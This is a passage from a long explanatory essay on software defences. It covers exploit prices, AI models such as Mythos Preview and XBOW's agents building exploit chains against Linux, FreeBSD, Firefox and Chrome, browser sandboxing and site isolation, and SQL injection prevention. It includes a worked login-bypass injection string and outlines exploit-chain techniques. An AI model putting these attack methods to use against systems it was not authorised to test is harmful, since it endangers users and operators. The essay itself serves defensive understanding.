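### Exploit prices and a second-hand market

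If exploits have become harder to build, they should also cost more, and brokers' advertised prices have risen. ForkLog traces the public market to Zerodium, a company founded in 2015 that published price lists and resold exploits mainly to government agencies. Check Point's *Graphology of an Exploit* (2020) notes that in 2019 a broker was offering up to $2 million for a zero-day attack that removed the iPhone's built-in restrictions. Zerodium's highest offer reached about $2.5 million, but by the mid-2020s richer rivals would pay enough to make even that unattractive.

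But ForkLog attributes the change partly to those rivals having more money, and partly to Apple and Google releasing updates faster, which shortened the useful life of an exploit. Neither means that exploits had become harder to write. The advertised figures are also maximums. In an interview on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, Dowd discussed a slide in which he had warned that the words "up to" heavily qualified the prices on Zerodium's list.

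Exploits can sell for much less than the advertised prices. *What Is a Bug Worth?* contrasts the $20 million maximum advertised by the broker Operation Zero with a US court case in which the broker paid about $162,000 per exploit. The two figures are probably for different kinds of product, since a complete chain for taking over a phone is worth much more than one of its parts.

Expensive exploits can also reach people who could never have afforded to develop them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes an iPhone exploit kit with 23 exploits in five complete chains. In February 2025, Google's researchers caught a customer of a commercial spyware vendor using part of it. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group used the same framework on compromised Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, criminals were using it on many fake Chinese financial sites to steal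 cryptocurrency. The researchers don't know how the kit changed hands, but suspect an active market in second-hand exploits.

Coruna gives a good idea of how much work Apple's mitigations made for attackers. Five of its exploits existed only to get past pointer authentication in the browser, and another five only to get past a separate protection for kernel memory. The developers needed five pointer-authentication exploits because each worked only on certain releases of iOS between 2019 and 2023. The mitigation had a lasting effect because the developers had to keep doing this work as Apple changed its software.

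The criminals who got the kit later didn't have to repeat that work. Mitigations make an exploit expensive to develop, but copying it still costs almost nothing. In September 2025 Apple wrote that the only system-level iPhone attacks it had seen in the wild came from mercenary spyware, which targets very few people. A few months later, the fake financial sites were attacking anyone who visited them with a vulnerable iPhone.

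Coruna was out of date by then. It worked only on iOS versions up to 17.2.1, released in December 2023, so anyone who kept their iPhone updated was safe from it. It also stopped running if the owner had turned on Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people at high risk. The mitigations had helped to limit the exploits to a few wealthy customers until Apple fixed the bugs, but that did little for people with old software. Later in March 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that several groups had adopted another iPhone exploit chain, DarkSword.

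### Linux and FreeBSD in April 2026

Most of this evidence dates from when writing an exploit took weeks of expert work. When Carlini and colleagues tested Mythos Preview in April 2026, they also asked it to turn the bugs it found into exploits, so their results show how well mitigations hold up against a fast, tireless attacker.

Mythos Preview found a number of bugs in the Linux kernel that allowed improper writes to memory, and many of them could be triggered over a network. But after several thousand scans it still had no working remote exploit, which Carlini and colleagues credit to Linux's layered defences. When it started from an ordinary account on the machine, however, it gained complete control in nearly a dozen cases by combining two to four bugs.

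The model usually combined bugs because of kernel ASLR, which hides the location of the kernel's code and data, so an attacker with a bug that writes to memory doesn't know where to write. In one successful chain, the model used the first bug to learn where the kernel was and the second to read an important data structure. It then used a third to write to memory that the kernel had already released, where it had arranged for useful data to be.

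Carlini and colleagues couldn't publish the details of most of these chains because the bugs were unpatched or only just patched. To show how the model worked, they gave it 100 known Linux bugs from 2024 and 2025. It chose 40 that looked exploitable and exploited more than half of them. They described two of these exploits in full. One used a single bug, took half a day and cost under $1,000. The other combined two bugs, took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Both needed a network-administration permission that most hardened machines don't give to ordinary users, so they were easier than some of the attacks on new bugs.

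The two-bug exploit took a lot of patient work. The first bug let the model read kernel memory one byte at a time, but a Linux mitigation blocked it from reading most of the places that hold useful secrets. The model worked out which kinds of memory were still readable and used only those to find the addresses it needed to take control with the second bug. In 2019 Miller said that new exploits rarely appeared within a month of a patch. His figures were for Windows, but if attackers can do this kind of work in a day, users everywhere have less time to install updates.

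Mythos Preview did produce a remote exploit for FreeBSD, another free operating system. It used a 17-year-old bug in the part of the kernel that shares files over a network. The code copied data from a network message into a space with 96 bytes left, but its length check allowed up to 400 bytes, so an attacker could write up to 304 bytes past the end. Anyone on the internet who could reach the file-sharing service could take over the machine.

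A canary should have caught this overflow, but FreeBSD's developers had used a compiler setting that adds canaries only to functions with character arrays, and the array that overflowed held integers. FreeBSD also didn't randomize the kernel's location, so the code the model reused was at a predictable address. The attack was too long for one message, so the model split it across six. Carlini and colleagues admit that someone reading the source code might have assumed that a canary made the bug harmless.

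The model failed to attack Linux remotely, where mitigations were in place, but succeeded against FreeBSD, where they were missing. This is evidence that mitigations help, but the bugs differed as well as the defences, so it isn't a controlled experiment. Several thousand scans by one model also don't prove that a remote attack on Linux is impossible.

Carlini and colleagues also tested whether models could exploit bugs in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs programs on web pages. The bugs came from Firefox 147, and Mozilla had fixed them in the next version. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced one 181 times and got most of the way to one in another 29 attempts. The test environment left out the browser's process sandbox and its other layers of defence, so the result shows a large improvement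 in writing the first part of a browser attack, but doesn't show that the model could have taken over a Firefox user's computer.

### Friction and hard barriers

Based on these results, Carlini and colleagues distinguish defences that create *friction*, making an attack "tedious, rather than impossible", from *hard barriers*, which block a step outright. They expect hard barriers to remain important but friction to become much less useful, because a model can get through tedious work quickly and many copies can work at once.

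Their two examples of hard barriers are odd choices, because attackers can get around both. Their own Linux exploit chains got past the first, kernel ASLR. The second is W^X, the rule behind DEP that memory may be writable or executable but never both. Return-oriented programming has been the standard way around it for many years, and Mythos Preview used that technique against FreeBSD.

It may be more useful to judge a defence by what an attacker needs to get past it. Repeated guessing won't defeat kernel ASLR if there are enough possible positions and a wrong guess crashes the machine. The attacker needs a leaked address, and how hard that is to get depends on where the attacker is. Somebody with an account on the computer can send the kernel many kinds of request and look for one that reveals an address. Mythos Preview found a case where the Linux kernel revealed one to ordinary programs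 by design. A remote attacker has far fewer options. Miller similarly described ASLR in 2010 as hiding the layout from attackers without local access. So kernel ASLR can be close to a hard barrier against a remote attacker and only friction against a local one, which fits the Linux results.

A defence that forces attackers to find an extra bug is also worth less when bugs are cheap to find. Suppose each bug in a four-bug chain takes $50,000 of an expert's time to find, or $200,000 in total. If a model can find each one for $500, the chain costs $2,000. The defences still quadruple the cost of the attack, but many more people can afford it.

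All these results are self-reported. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports it couldn't yet release. These will let outsiders confirm that the documents existed in April, though not that their claims are right. The failure to attack Linux remotely is a little more credible than the successes, because it doesn't make the model look powerful.

A follow-up in May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), had more outside involvement and reported results on two new academic benchmarks. The larger, ExploitGym, contains 898 vulnerabilities that developers had already patched. Mythos Preview exploited the intended vulnerability in 157 cases, within two hours each, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. But the standard version of the test runs with security mitigations switched off, so it provides little evidence of how well those mitigations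 work.

ExploitBench is more informative. It tests models on 41 patched bugs in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. V8's internal sandbox, which is meant to confine the damage from such bugs, stays on. Mythos Preview got past the sandbox and ran code of its choice in 21 cases. No other model did so with the same tools, though one did in two cases with a private set of tools. Anthropic ran the tests on its own models, and the benchmark's developers checked the results and transcripts.

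One of those developers, Seunghyun Lee, looked closely at an exploit for a bug from 2023. Public exploits for the bug worked only some of the time, which matters to an attacker who may get a single attempt. Lee had discussed a more reliable approach with the person who wrote the original exploit, but they quickly dropped the idea because it was too complicated. Mythos Preview implemented that approach, and it worked almost every time.

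## Browser sandboxing and site isolation

When exploit mitigations fail and an attacker takes control of a program, a sandbox limits the damage by restricting what the program can do. Web browsers are the best-documented example, because they run code from every site their users visit and attackers have spent nearly 20 years trying to break out of their sandboxes.

Google designed Chrome around a sandbox from the start. Chromium Blog's *A new approach to browser security* (2008), published a month after Chrome's launch, explains that perfect code was "almost impossible" in a project that large, and that a browser spends most of its time handling input that may be malicious. So the developers assumed that attackers would find bugs and planned for what would happen next.

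### Splitting the browser in two

Older browsers ran as a single program with all the privileges of the person using them. An attacker who took control of the code that decodes images could also read that person's files or install malware. In *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, Barth, Jackson and Reis describe how Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, separated these privileges.

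Chromium draws web pages in processes called *renderers*, usually one for each tab. A renderer does the complicated work that had produced most browser vulnerabilities, such as reading a page's code, decoding its images and running its JavaScript. A separate *browser process* manages passwords, cookies, windows and network connections. When the browser process downloads a site's tab icon, it sends the file to a renderer for decoding and gets back a plain grid of pixels. A bug in the image decoder therefore can't give an attacker control of the browser process.

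On Windows, each renderer runs with a restricted security token, the credential Windows checks when a program tries to open a file or another protected object. Almost every check fails with this token, so the renderer has to send a request to the browser process for nearly anything outside its own memory. The browser process treats each request as if an attacker might have written it.

The browser process gives the renderer as little access as it can. To upload a photo, the user picks it in a window that the browser process controls, and the renderer gets permission to upload only that file. Keystrokes go first to the browser process, which passes on only those meant for the page. The browser process also refuses most requests for URLs that point to files on the user's disk.

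### One malicious page, step by step

An attacker who wants to install malware through Chrome has to get through several stages.

1. **Somebody opens the page.** This is cheap. Barth and colleagues put the cost of a domain name and a security certificate at about $5, and an earlier study had attracted a quarter of a million users for about $50. So far the attacker can do only what any website can do, and still needs a bug in the renderer.
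2. **The attacker controls the renderer.** This takes a bug, perhaps in the JavaScript engine, and a way past mitigations such as address randomization. In an older browser, the attacker would now have the user's privileges. In Chrome, the attacker can misuse whatever data the renderer holds, but can't open the user's files or install anything. That requires a way out of the sandbox.
3. **The attacker looks for a way out.** One option is to send the browser process a request that triggers a bug there. Another is to attack the operating system's kernel through the few system functions that the renderer can still use. Either way, the attacker needs another vulnerability.
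4. **The attacker controls the browser process.** The attacker can now read the user's files and install malware. Taking over the whole machine may need one more bug, in the operating system. On a phone, the system also confines the browser as a whole, so even reading another app's data normally takes that extra bug.

### How many past flaws the sandbox would have contained

To estimate how much the design would help, Barth and colleagues examined the vulnerabilities that Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had patched between July 2007 and July 2008. They worked out which part of Chromium each bug would have been in if Chromium had shared it. Of 129 vulnerabilities, 87 would have been in the renderer.

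The most serious vulnerabilities were the 54 that let an attacker run code. Of these, 38 (70%) would have been in the renderer, where the sandbox would confine the attacker. Another 11 would have been in the browser process, and the remaining five didn't fit either category. Sandboxing more of the browser wouldn't have helped much with the 11, because eight came from passing unchecked input to the operating system, and some part of the browser has to call the operating system.

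The 70% figure assumes that the attacker has no second bug to escape the sandbox, so it is closer to the share of attacks that would have become harder than to the share that would have failed. The early design also had a large gap, because plug-ins such as Flash ran outside the sandbox with all of the user's privileges. Existing plug-ins and websites depended on this.

Before Chromium's first public release, its developers learned of a flaw in the library that the renderer used to read XML, a format for structured documents. An XML document can instruct the software reading it to insert content from another address, and the renderer passed these requests to the browser process without checking them. When the developers built an attack that requested a file on the user's disk, the browser process blocked the request. But when the attack requested a page from another website, the browser process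 fetched it, because renderers ordinarily request pages from other websites.

The 2008 design protected the user's computer from the web, but it didn't protect websites from each other, a limit Barth and colleagues had accepted. An attacker who controlled a renderer could obtain cookies for every site the user had logged in to and read every password saved in the browser.

### Separating websites from each other

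Over the next decade people moved more of their private lives onto websites, so stealing data from a bank's site could be worth as much as reading files on the disk. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes Google's solution, which was to give each website its own renderers. The project was already under way when the disclosure of Spectre, a flaw in how modern processors work, made it urgent.

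Spectre exploits the predictions a processor makes to save time. Suppose a program checks that a position is inside a list before reading the byte there. The processor may predict that the check will pass, read a secret byte beyond the end of the list, and use that byte to choose which of 256 places in memory to load from. When the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it loaded stays in its cache, a small store of fast memory. The attacker then times a read from each of the 256 places, and the fastest one reveals the byte.

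Researchers showed that JavaScript on a web page could read anything in its own renderer's memory this way, even if the browser had no bugs. Browser makers first made the clocks available to JavaScript less precise, so that pages couldn't measure such small timing differences. But attackers can build a clock in many ways, and they can magnify the differences until a coarse clock is enough. Chrome's developers also changed the code their JavaScript compiler produced, which slowed some programs by up to 15% and still didn't cover every variant of the attack.

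Site isolation protects other sites' data even if the attack succeeds. The attacker's page can still read everything in its own renderer, but the bank's data is in a different one. Once site isolation was in place on desktop computers, Chrome's developers restored the precise clocks and removed the compiler changes.

Site isolation took a lot of work to build. A news page might include an advert from a second site and a video from a third, and all of them used to share a renderer. Chrome now draws each in a separate process and combines the results on screen. A malicious page can also request another site's private data as if it were an image. The data won't display, but without a further check it would still reach the renderer's memory. Chrome therefore inspects these responses and withholds those it can identify as web pages or certain kinds of data file.

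The browser process also records which site each renderer belongs to. If the attacker's renderer requests the bank's cookies, the browser process can block the request and shut the renderer down, since an uncompromised renderer would never make that request.

Chrome's site isolation project took five years. About 350 people contributed, adding or changing some 450,000 lines of code. In a test on Chrome's users, the typical number of renderer processes rose from 4.4 to 6.2, but each used less memory, so the browser's total memory use rose by 9–13%. Pages took at most 2.25% longer to begin appearing, although going back to a recent page slowed down more. Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document* dates the desktop launch to Chrome 67, which came out in 2018. On Android, where memory is scarcer, Chrome 77 isolated only sites that users log in to.

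Mozilla began a similar project for Firefox in April 2018 and started releasing it three years later. Mozilla engineer Anny Gakhokidze said that separate processes were the only way to get the memory protection that Spectre required (The Hacker News, 2021).

Reis and colleagues also checked whether site isolation helped with ordinary bugs. They found 94 bugs reported in Chrome from 2014 to 2018 that let one site read another's pages, and concluded that the new design blocked this kind of attack. Chrome received nine such reports in the six months before the desktop launch, about the average for 2014 to 2018, and two in the six months after. Site isolation limited the harm from those two. But two is a small number, and six months is too short to show a lasting gain. Some bug hunters may also have lost interest in flaws that were no longer useful on desktops.

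Chrome can still run two addresses under the same domain, such as mail.example.com and shop.example.com, in one process because it treats them as one site. It also lets pages load images and scripts from other sites into their own processes, and Reis and colleagues counted 14 bugs that exposed images or media in this way. Site isolation depends on the operating system and processor to keep processes apart, and some attacks related to Spectre can leak data between them.

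### Attacks on Internet Explorer and Adobe Reader

Estimates based on old bugs can't show what attackers do once a sandbox is in use. *Some Vulnerabilities Are Different Than Others* (Nayak, Marino and colleagues, 2014) used records of real attacks, collected by Symantec's security software from more than six million Windows computers over four years. The researchers matched each attempted attack to a known vulnerability and checked that the targeted product was installed on the computer.

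The largest change was in Adobe Reader, the PDF viewer, which gained a sandbox in version 10. Attackers tried to exploit Reader on 24% of the computers with version 9 and 0.02% of those with version 10. Internet Explorer gained a sandbox in version 7, and the share of computers attacked through the browser fell from 3.5% with version 6 to 0.2%.

The sandbox probably accounts for only part of the improvement in Internet Explorer. Microsoft also removed several old features from version 7 to give attackers less code to target. The sandbox was available only on Windows Vista, so people running Internet Explorer 7 on Windows XP did not have it. Vista also brought address randomization and other defences. Even on Vista, the sandbox stopped an attacker from changing the user's files but not from reading them.

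One bug distorts the comparison between Reader 9 and Reader 10, which otherwise looks like a cleaner case because the sandbox is the only security change in version 10 that Nayak and colleagues mention. Attackers used this 2009 flaw almost 20 times as often as the next most popular flaw in any of the applications studied. It was public before Reader 10 came out and didn't affect that version, so it raised the figures for Reader 9 alone.

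Counting the different vulnerabilities that attackers used, instead of the computers they attacked, reduces the influence of that one bug. This count fell from 29 in Reader 9 to 13 in Reader 10 and 5 in Reader 11. As a share of all known vulnerabilities in each version, it fell from 11% to 8% and then 6%. These are real improvements, but far smaller than a drop from 24% to 0.02%.

Attackers have had less time to work on newer versions, but that probably explains little of why those versions look better, because about 90% of the exploits that the researchers could date appeared within roughly three months of the vulnerability becoming public. Nayak and colleagues caution that they couldn't separate the effects of defences that were introduced together. In his summary, *Exploited Vulnerabilities and Exercised Attack Surfaces*, Dumitraș, one of the researchers, adds a hint that criminals were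 running short of exploits. In 2013 the developer of Blackhole, a popular kit for attacking browsers, advertised a $100,000 budget for buying new ones.

### Sandbox escapes in Firefox

When Mozilla used AI models to search Firefox for bugs in 2026, it first had an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, look for sandbox escapes. Fuzzers are poor at finding these because an escape often depends on several processes exchanging messages in a particular order. Mozilla let the models rewrite any code that runs inside the sandbox, so they could act like an attacker who had already broken into the renderer.

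Of the 12 bug reports that Mozilla chose to publish, five describe a way through one of Firefox's sandbox boundaries. One involved the value NaN ("not a number"), which computers use for results such as zero divided by zero. Many different patterns of bits count as NaN, and Firefox's JavaScript engine uses the spare patterns to store the memory addresses of objects. A compromised renderer could send the privileged process a NaN with carefully chosen bits, and the privileged process would wrongly treat it as the address of a real object.

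Another bug let a compromised renderer send an image for the privileged process to decode as wallpaper. An attacker who also knew of a bug in the image decoder could have used it to escape the sandbox. Chromium's designers had kept icon decoding out of their browser process in 2008 for this reason. A single new feature can therefore weaken a browser's sandbox if it does risky work in the privileged process.

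### The frozen prototypes

The models also repeatedly tried, and failed, to escape through *prototype pollution*. Mozilla wrote much of Firefox's privileged process in JavaScript, where objects can inherit properties from a shared object called a *prototype*. When a program reads a property that an object lacks, JavaScript looks for it on the prototype. Most objects ultimately inherit from the same prototype, so an attacker who pollutes it by adding a property makes that property appear on nearly every object in the program.

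Manfred Paul used prototype pollution to break out of Firefox's sandbox at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in 2022. Lotfi (2022) explains the attack in *But You Told Me You Were Safe*. Paul had already taken over the renderer with another bug. He escaped through the part of the privileged process that stores notifications from websites. It filed each notification under the name of the site that sent it, and it accepted whatever name the renderer supplied. Paul gave the name as "__proto__", which in JavaScript refers to the prototype, so Firefox wrote his data to the shared prototype instead of the list of notifications.

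Paul still needed privileged code that would act on the new property. When a tab crashes, Firefox restores it by copying a saved set of properties back to the tab, and the code that did this also copied inherited ones. Paul opened a background tab and crashed it on purpose. Firefox restored the tab and copied his property to it. The property contained a script, which ran with full privileges and let him turn off the sandbox for any new tab.

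Mozilla quickly fixed the notification code, which blocked Paul's attack. But any other component that accepted an unchecked name could have the same flaw, and Mozilla had received several clever reports of this type, so its engineers made a second change. Mozilla's *Try to automatically seal Object/Array/Function constructors/prototypes in the shared system global*, the record of that work, calls the first repair a "spot fix" and the second a "structural fix".

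The structural fix was to freeze the basic prototypes in the environment that Firefox's privileged modules share. Code can't add properties to a frozen object or change its existing ones. A component might still accept "__proto__" as a name, but the attacker's data never reaches the prototype, so no other code can pick it up. The engineers didn't have to find every component with this mistake, and new components get the same protection.

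An early version of the freeze also covered browser windows, but it broke a testing tool that replaced one of JavaScript's built-in functions, and a library in Firefox's developer tools caused similar trouble. The engineers then limited the freeze to the shared environment. One of them argued that this sort of breakage there was "probably a feature rather than a bug" because nothing in that environment should be altering shared prototypes.

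Mozilla didn't name the change in its 2026 account, but the description matches this one. When engineers read the logs of the AI searches, they saw many attempts to escape by prototype pollution, all of which the frozen prototypes had stopped. They wrote that seeing this was more rewarding than finding and fixing more bugs.

This is unusually good evidence that fixing a whole bug class at once works. When attacks on a product decline, it's often unclear whether the defence worked or attackers stopped trying. Here the logs recorded both the attempts and the failures. The models were also capable of escaping, since they found other ways out of the same sandbox. The engineers had made the change about four years earlier, without knowing which components the models would target.

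But Mozilla didn't publish the number of attempts or say how many would have succeeded without the change. It could estimate how many by running the same models on a copy of Firefox with the prototypes unfrozen. The models may have tried prototype pollution so often because they had learned about it from public write-ups such as Lotfi's. An attacker who knew the prototypes were frozen would have tried something else sooner.

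### Full browser attacks in 2026

The blogger Alderson argued that AI was putting sandboxes at risk, and that if they failed, one malicious advert could take over millions of devices. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview's success against Firefox's JavaScript engine, but that test left out the process sandbox. In August, the security company XBOW used AI agents to get past Chrome's process sandbox.

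*Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) describes how XBOW built a complete exploit chain between 2 and 7 August. It combined a bug in Chrome's JavaScript compiler, another in the code that decodes animated images, and a third in Crashpad, Chrome's crash-reporting system. Opening a web page was enough to start the Calculator program on the user's computer, a traditional way to prove that an attacker can run anything. XBOW's staff divided the work into smaller goals that agents pursued in parallel, instead of asking one agent for the whole chain.

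According to Dolan-Gavitt, a team of four would have needed six to nine months for such a chain before language models, and XBOW's first one took two months. XBOW has an interest in making its agents look fast, and the six-day figure doesn't include how much computing power or expert help they needed. But Google checked the result and paid for it, so the chain itself is not in doubt. The sandbox still forced XBOW to find more bugs, but finding them didn't take very long.

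Google's rewards give a rough idea of how much more a complete chain is worth than a bug that only works inside the sandbox. XBOW received $250,000, the first full-chain reward under rules that Google introduced in April 2026. Of two researchers who reported bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine in August 2026, one received $1,000 (Help Net Security, *Google patches actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-85046)*, 2026) and the other $2,500 (Help Net Security, *Google fixes yet another actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-87491)*, 2026). The comparison is inexact because XBOW delivered three bugs and a working attack.

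Attackers had working exploits for both bugs by the time Google fixed them in early September, which brought the year's total of exploited Chrome zero-days to seven. Each bug let an attacker run code only inside the sandbox. Google didn't disclose what else the attackers used, so outsiders can't tell whether they escaped the sandbox or settled for the data that one renderer could reach.

In November, Google confirmed that attackers were exploiting another Chrome bug, in libxslt, a library that converts XML documents into web pages. Information Age's *Melbourne researcher discovers Chrome bug in 27yo code* reports that the library dates from 1999. Arni Hardarson, who reported the bug, said it could give an attacker access to data in the sandboxed process but couldn't by itself take over a computer. Google had announced in October 2025 that it would drop libxslt because old, complex code like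 this is prone to memory-safety bugs. It patched this bug in early November, and on 17 November it ended Chrome's support for the feature that used the library.

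## Parameterized queries and the removal of injection bugs

Exploit mitigations and sandboxes are designed for programs that contain bugs. *Prevention by construction* is a more ambitious approach that uses tools or languages to make a class of bugs impossible, or nearly impossible, to write. One of the oldest examples is a defence against *injection*, an attack in which a program runs an outsider's data as a command.

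### A login form with a hole in it

Many websites keep their data in a database and retrieve it by sending queries in a language called SQL. Suppose a site checks logins by joining whatever the user typed to some text of its own. (A real site should store passwords in scrambled form, but the flaw would be the same.)

```
"SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "' AND password = '" + password + "'"
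```

If Margaret enters her name and the password "tulip42", the database receives this query and returns her account number only if both match:

```
SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = 'Margaret' AND password = 'tulip42'
```

An attacker who doesn't know her password can enter the name `Margaret' -- ` and any password at all. The database then receives:

```
SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = 'Margaret' -- ' AND password = 'x'
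```

The attacker's apostrophe ends the name early, and two hyphens turn the rest of the line into a comment, which the database ignores. The database never checks the password, so the attacker logs in as Margaret. Other inputs can make a vulnerable query return or change data that the attacker shouldn't be able to access.

A parameterized query has placeholders where the values will go:

```
SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = ? AND password = ?
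```

The program sends this text and the two values separately. The database first parses the text as a request for a row whose name equals one value and whose password equals another, and only then uses the values. If the attacker enters `Margaret' -- ` again, the database searches for a user with that exact name and finds nobody.

No other characters would work either, because the part of the database that interprets SQL never reads the values. Some database libraries only imitate this by neutralizing special characters and then inserting the values into the SQL text, so they are only as safe as their neutralizing code. Full protection depends on keeping commands and data apart, which today's language models can't do reliably when they face prompt injection.

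### Why filtering is worse

Developers have often kept joining user input to the query text and tried to remove dangerous characters from the input first. The simplest rule is to reject apostrophes, but that also rejects names like O'Brien. A better rule is to double every apostrophe, since SQL treats two in a row inside quoted text as one ordinary apostrophe.

Doubling apostrophes does nothing if the query has no quotation marks around the input. Suppose a page looks up an order with `WHERE id = ` followed by whatever the browser sent as the order number. An attacker can send `7 OR 1=1`, which contains no apostrophes to double. Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns every order in the table.

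Developers also lose track of which text they have cleaned. In *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety*, Kern (2024) points out that a developer who reads a stored string may be unable to tell whether anyone made it safe before it was saved. A site might use a parameterized query to save the name `Margaret' -- ` harmlessly. A reporting script could later insert the saved name directly into the text of a new query and trigger the attack.

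Kern, a security engineer at Google, argues that training developers to be careful doesn't eliminate injection bugs, because even experts sometimes make mistakes and a large application gives them many chances to. Suppose an application builds queries in 500 places, and its developers get each one right 99.9% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, there is still a 39% chance that at least one query is wrong.

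### Queries that placeholders don't cover

A placeholder can only stand for a value. The database needs a query's table and column names before it can work out the query's structure, so a developer can't use placeholders for them. A shop that lets customers sort products by price or date runs into this problem, because the customer's choice determines a column name. The safe solution is to write both versions of the query into the program and use the customer's choice only to select one.

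A search form with optional fields needs a different query for each combination of fields the customer fills in. Ten optional fields allow 1,024 combinations, so writing each query by hand is impractical. Instead, the program can add a fragment such as `AND colour = ?` for each completed field and send the values separately. This is safe as long as a developer wrote every fragment.

Developers can easily break that condition without noticing. *Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025) describes a function, getWidgetsBy, that accepts an SQL condition and joins it to a query. Nobody can tell from the function alone whether it is safe, because that depends on what the rest of the program passes to it. A reviewer has to check every call to the function, and check again whenever someone adds another.

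### Turning the advice into a rule

Parameterized queries only help if developers use them, and most database libraries leave that choice to them. On the OpenSSF podcast *What's in the SOSS* (2024), the host, Omkhar Arasaratnam, said the industry had tried web application firewalls and all kinds of input validation. Kern replied that the root cause was the design of the interfaces, which accept any string and make developers responsible for building it safely.

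The Go programming language's standard database library has a method called Query, which will run a properly parameterized query but will also run one with an attacker's text joined to it. Once a program has joined two strings, the result is a sequence of characters with no record of where each part came from, so the library can't distinguish the safe query from the dangerous one.

Google changed the internal interface to its Spanner database to reject ordinary strings and accept only values of a special type, TrustedSqlString. A program can create these values only from trusted sources, such as text that a developer typed into the source code. The compiler can verify this because that text exists before any user enters anything.

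Developers can join several trusted pieces to build a complicated query, but TrustedSqlString has no method for adding an ordinary string. Anyone who tries to join a customer's name to a query gets a compile error. To fix it, the developer has to send the name as a parameter, so even someone who has never heard of SQL injection writes the safe version.

Developers in a hurry could still bypass the new interface and call the old one, so Kern recommends automated checks that reject direct calls to risky functions, with a list of exceptions that only experts can approve. The error message should point to the safe alternative. He considers this better than a compulsory training course because developers get the guidance when they need it.

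The compiler would still accept code that looks up each character of an untrusted string in a table of single letters written into the source code, then joins those letters into a TrustedSqlString. Kern says this isn't a significant problem at Google, because such code looks so obviously wrong that trusted developers are very unlikely to write it. The system prevents honest mistakes but gives no assurance against a malicious author. That is enough to stop someone attacking a login form from outside, since they can't edit the site's source code, but it would be less reassuring if the code came from an AI system that nobody had reason to trust.

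### The same method for web pages

Cross-site scripting, the flaw that let elspood plant scripts in the same client's pages every year, has the same underlying cause as SQL injection.

*If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile* (Wang, Bangert and Kern, 2021) gives the example of a page that displays "You are searching:" followed by a search term from the page's web address. The page inserts the term through innerHTML, which treats text as HTML, the language of web pages. An attacker can post a link to this page with HTML as the search term. The HTML tries to load an image that doesn't exist and runs a script when loading fails. When somebody follows the link, the script runs as though it belonged to the search site, and it can send the attacker private information such as the user's cookies for that site.

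Text that is harmless in one part of a web page can be dangerous in another. An address beginning with "javascript:" does nothing when the page displays it as text, but it can run code when someone clicks a link to it. So Google created six types for different uses, including SafeHtml for page content and SafeUrl for links. It also extended its compilers to reject code that uses innerHTML and similar features directly.

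A program can produce these safe values in four ways. It can use text from the source code, or fill in a developer's template that encodes each inserted value for its position on the page. It can also run untrusted text through a sanitizer, which removes anything that might execute. If none of these is flexible enough, a developer can convert the text directly, but a security expert must review the code first.

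A sanitizer is still a filter, so this part of the defence is weaker than a parameterized query. But specialists maintain it in one place, and it is deliberately strict. It removes every script written into an HTML tag, even harmless ones, because it can't distinguish safe scripts from unsafe ones.

JavaScript also lets developers write code that makes the compiler get a value's type wrong. Wang and colleagues show a two-line trick that gets a dangerous link past their own checks. Like Kern, they rely on code review to catch anyone who does this on purpose.

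Google's work on these types led to a web standard, Trusted Types, in which the browser checks values while the page is running. If a page passes an ordinary string to innerHTML, the browser can report the file and line responsible, as web.dev's *Prevent DOM-based cross-site scripting vulnerabilities with Trusted Types* explains. This helps developers find the parts of an old website that need to change.

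### Results at Google

Google began requiring the compiler checks for all its JavaScript in early 2018. Much of the existing code would have failed them, and rewriting it all at once would have stopped other work. So the security team automatically exempted old code and enforced the rule on new code. Some teams then cleaned up their old code, while others waited for it to be replaced during normal development. By the end of 2020, Google had more than a million JavaScript files, and fewer than 1% of them still had an exemption from any of the checks.

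The rule didn't create much extra work for the experts. From October 2018 to February 2019, they received fewer than eight exemption requests a week on average, while Google's engineers submitted about 10,000 changes involving JavaScript every week. If the safe interfaces had been too restrictive for ordinary work, the experts would have received far more requests.

Wang and colleagues first looked at one product whose developers had adopted the rule early. Reports of cross-site scripting flaws of the kind in the search example fell from 10 in the year before adoption to two during the year it took to clean up the code, and one in the year after. The numbers are small, and a team that volunteers to adopt a rule early is probably more careful than most.

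Their company-wide data comes from Google's bug bounty programme. From 2018, this kind of cross-site scripting made up a steadily smaller share of the serious reports. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that other defences introduced in the same period may have contributed, and they ran no controlled experiment to separate the effects.

The location of the remaining flaws is better evidence. A growing proportion were in old code that was exempt from using the safe interfaces, even though the amount of that code was shrinking. We would expect this pattern if the compiler was keeping flaws out of new code, whereas defences that worked equally well on old and new code would not have produced it.

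The improvement has lasted. According to *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety*, large Google applications such as Gmail each used to have tens of cross-site scripting vulnerabilities a year, but by 2024 the total for all applications built on the protected frameworks was in the low single digits. Kern's 2025 report gives a lower figure, an average of less than one reported vulnerability a year in total across hundreds of applications. The 2024 figure may be higher because it includes some old components that were still exempt. Nobody has ever reported a cross-site scripting flaw in the web version of Google Photos, which used these frameworks from the start.

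Kern says that hundreds of applications using the secure database interfaces have had no reported SQL injection vulnerabilities in more than a decade. He doesn't say how many they had before, so the size of the improvement is easier to judge for cross-site scripting.

All these figures come from Google, and Kern helped develop the system he is assessing. The figures also count only reported flaws. But Google had paid outsiders millions of dollars for reports of cross-site scripting, so people had a good reason to keep looking for it. The cross-site scripting results are therefore strong evidence of a lasting gain.

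### Results everywhere else

SQL injection persists in software as a whole. In March 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI said it was still prevalent, despite two decades of documentation and effective defences. CISA's *Secure by Design Alert* notes that others had considered such flaws "unforgivable" since at least 2007.

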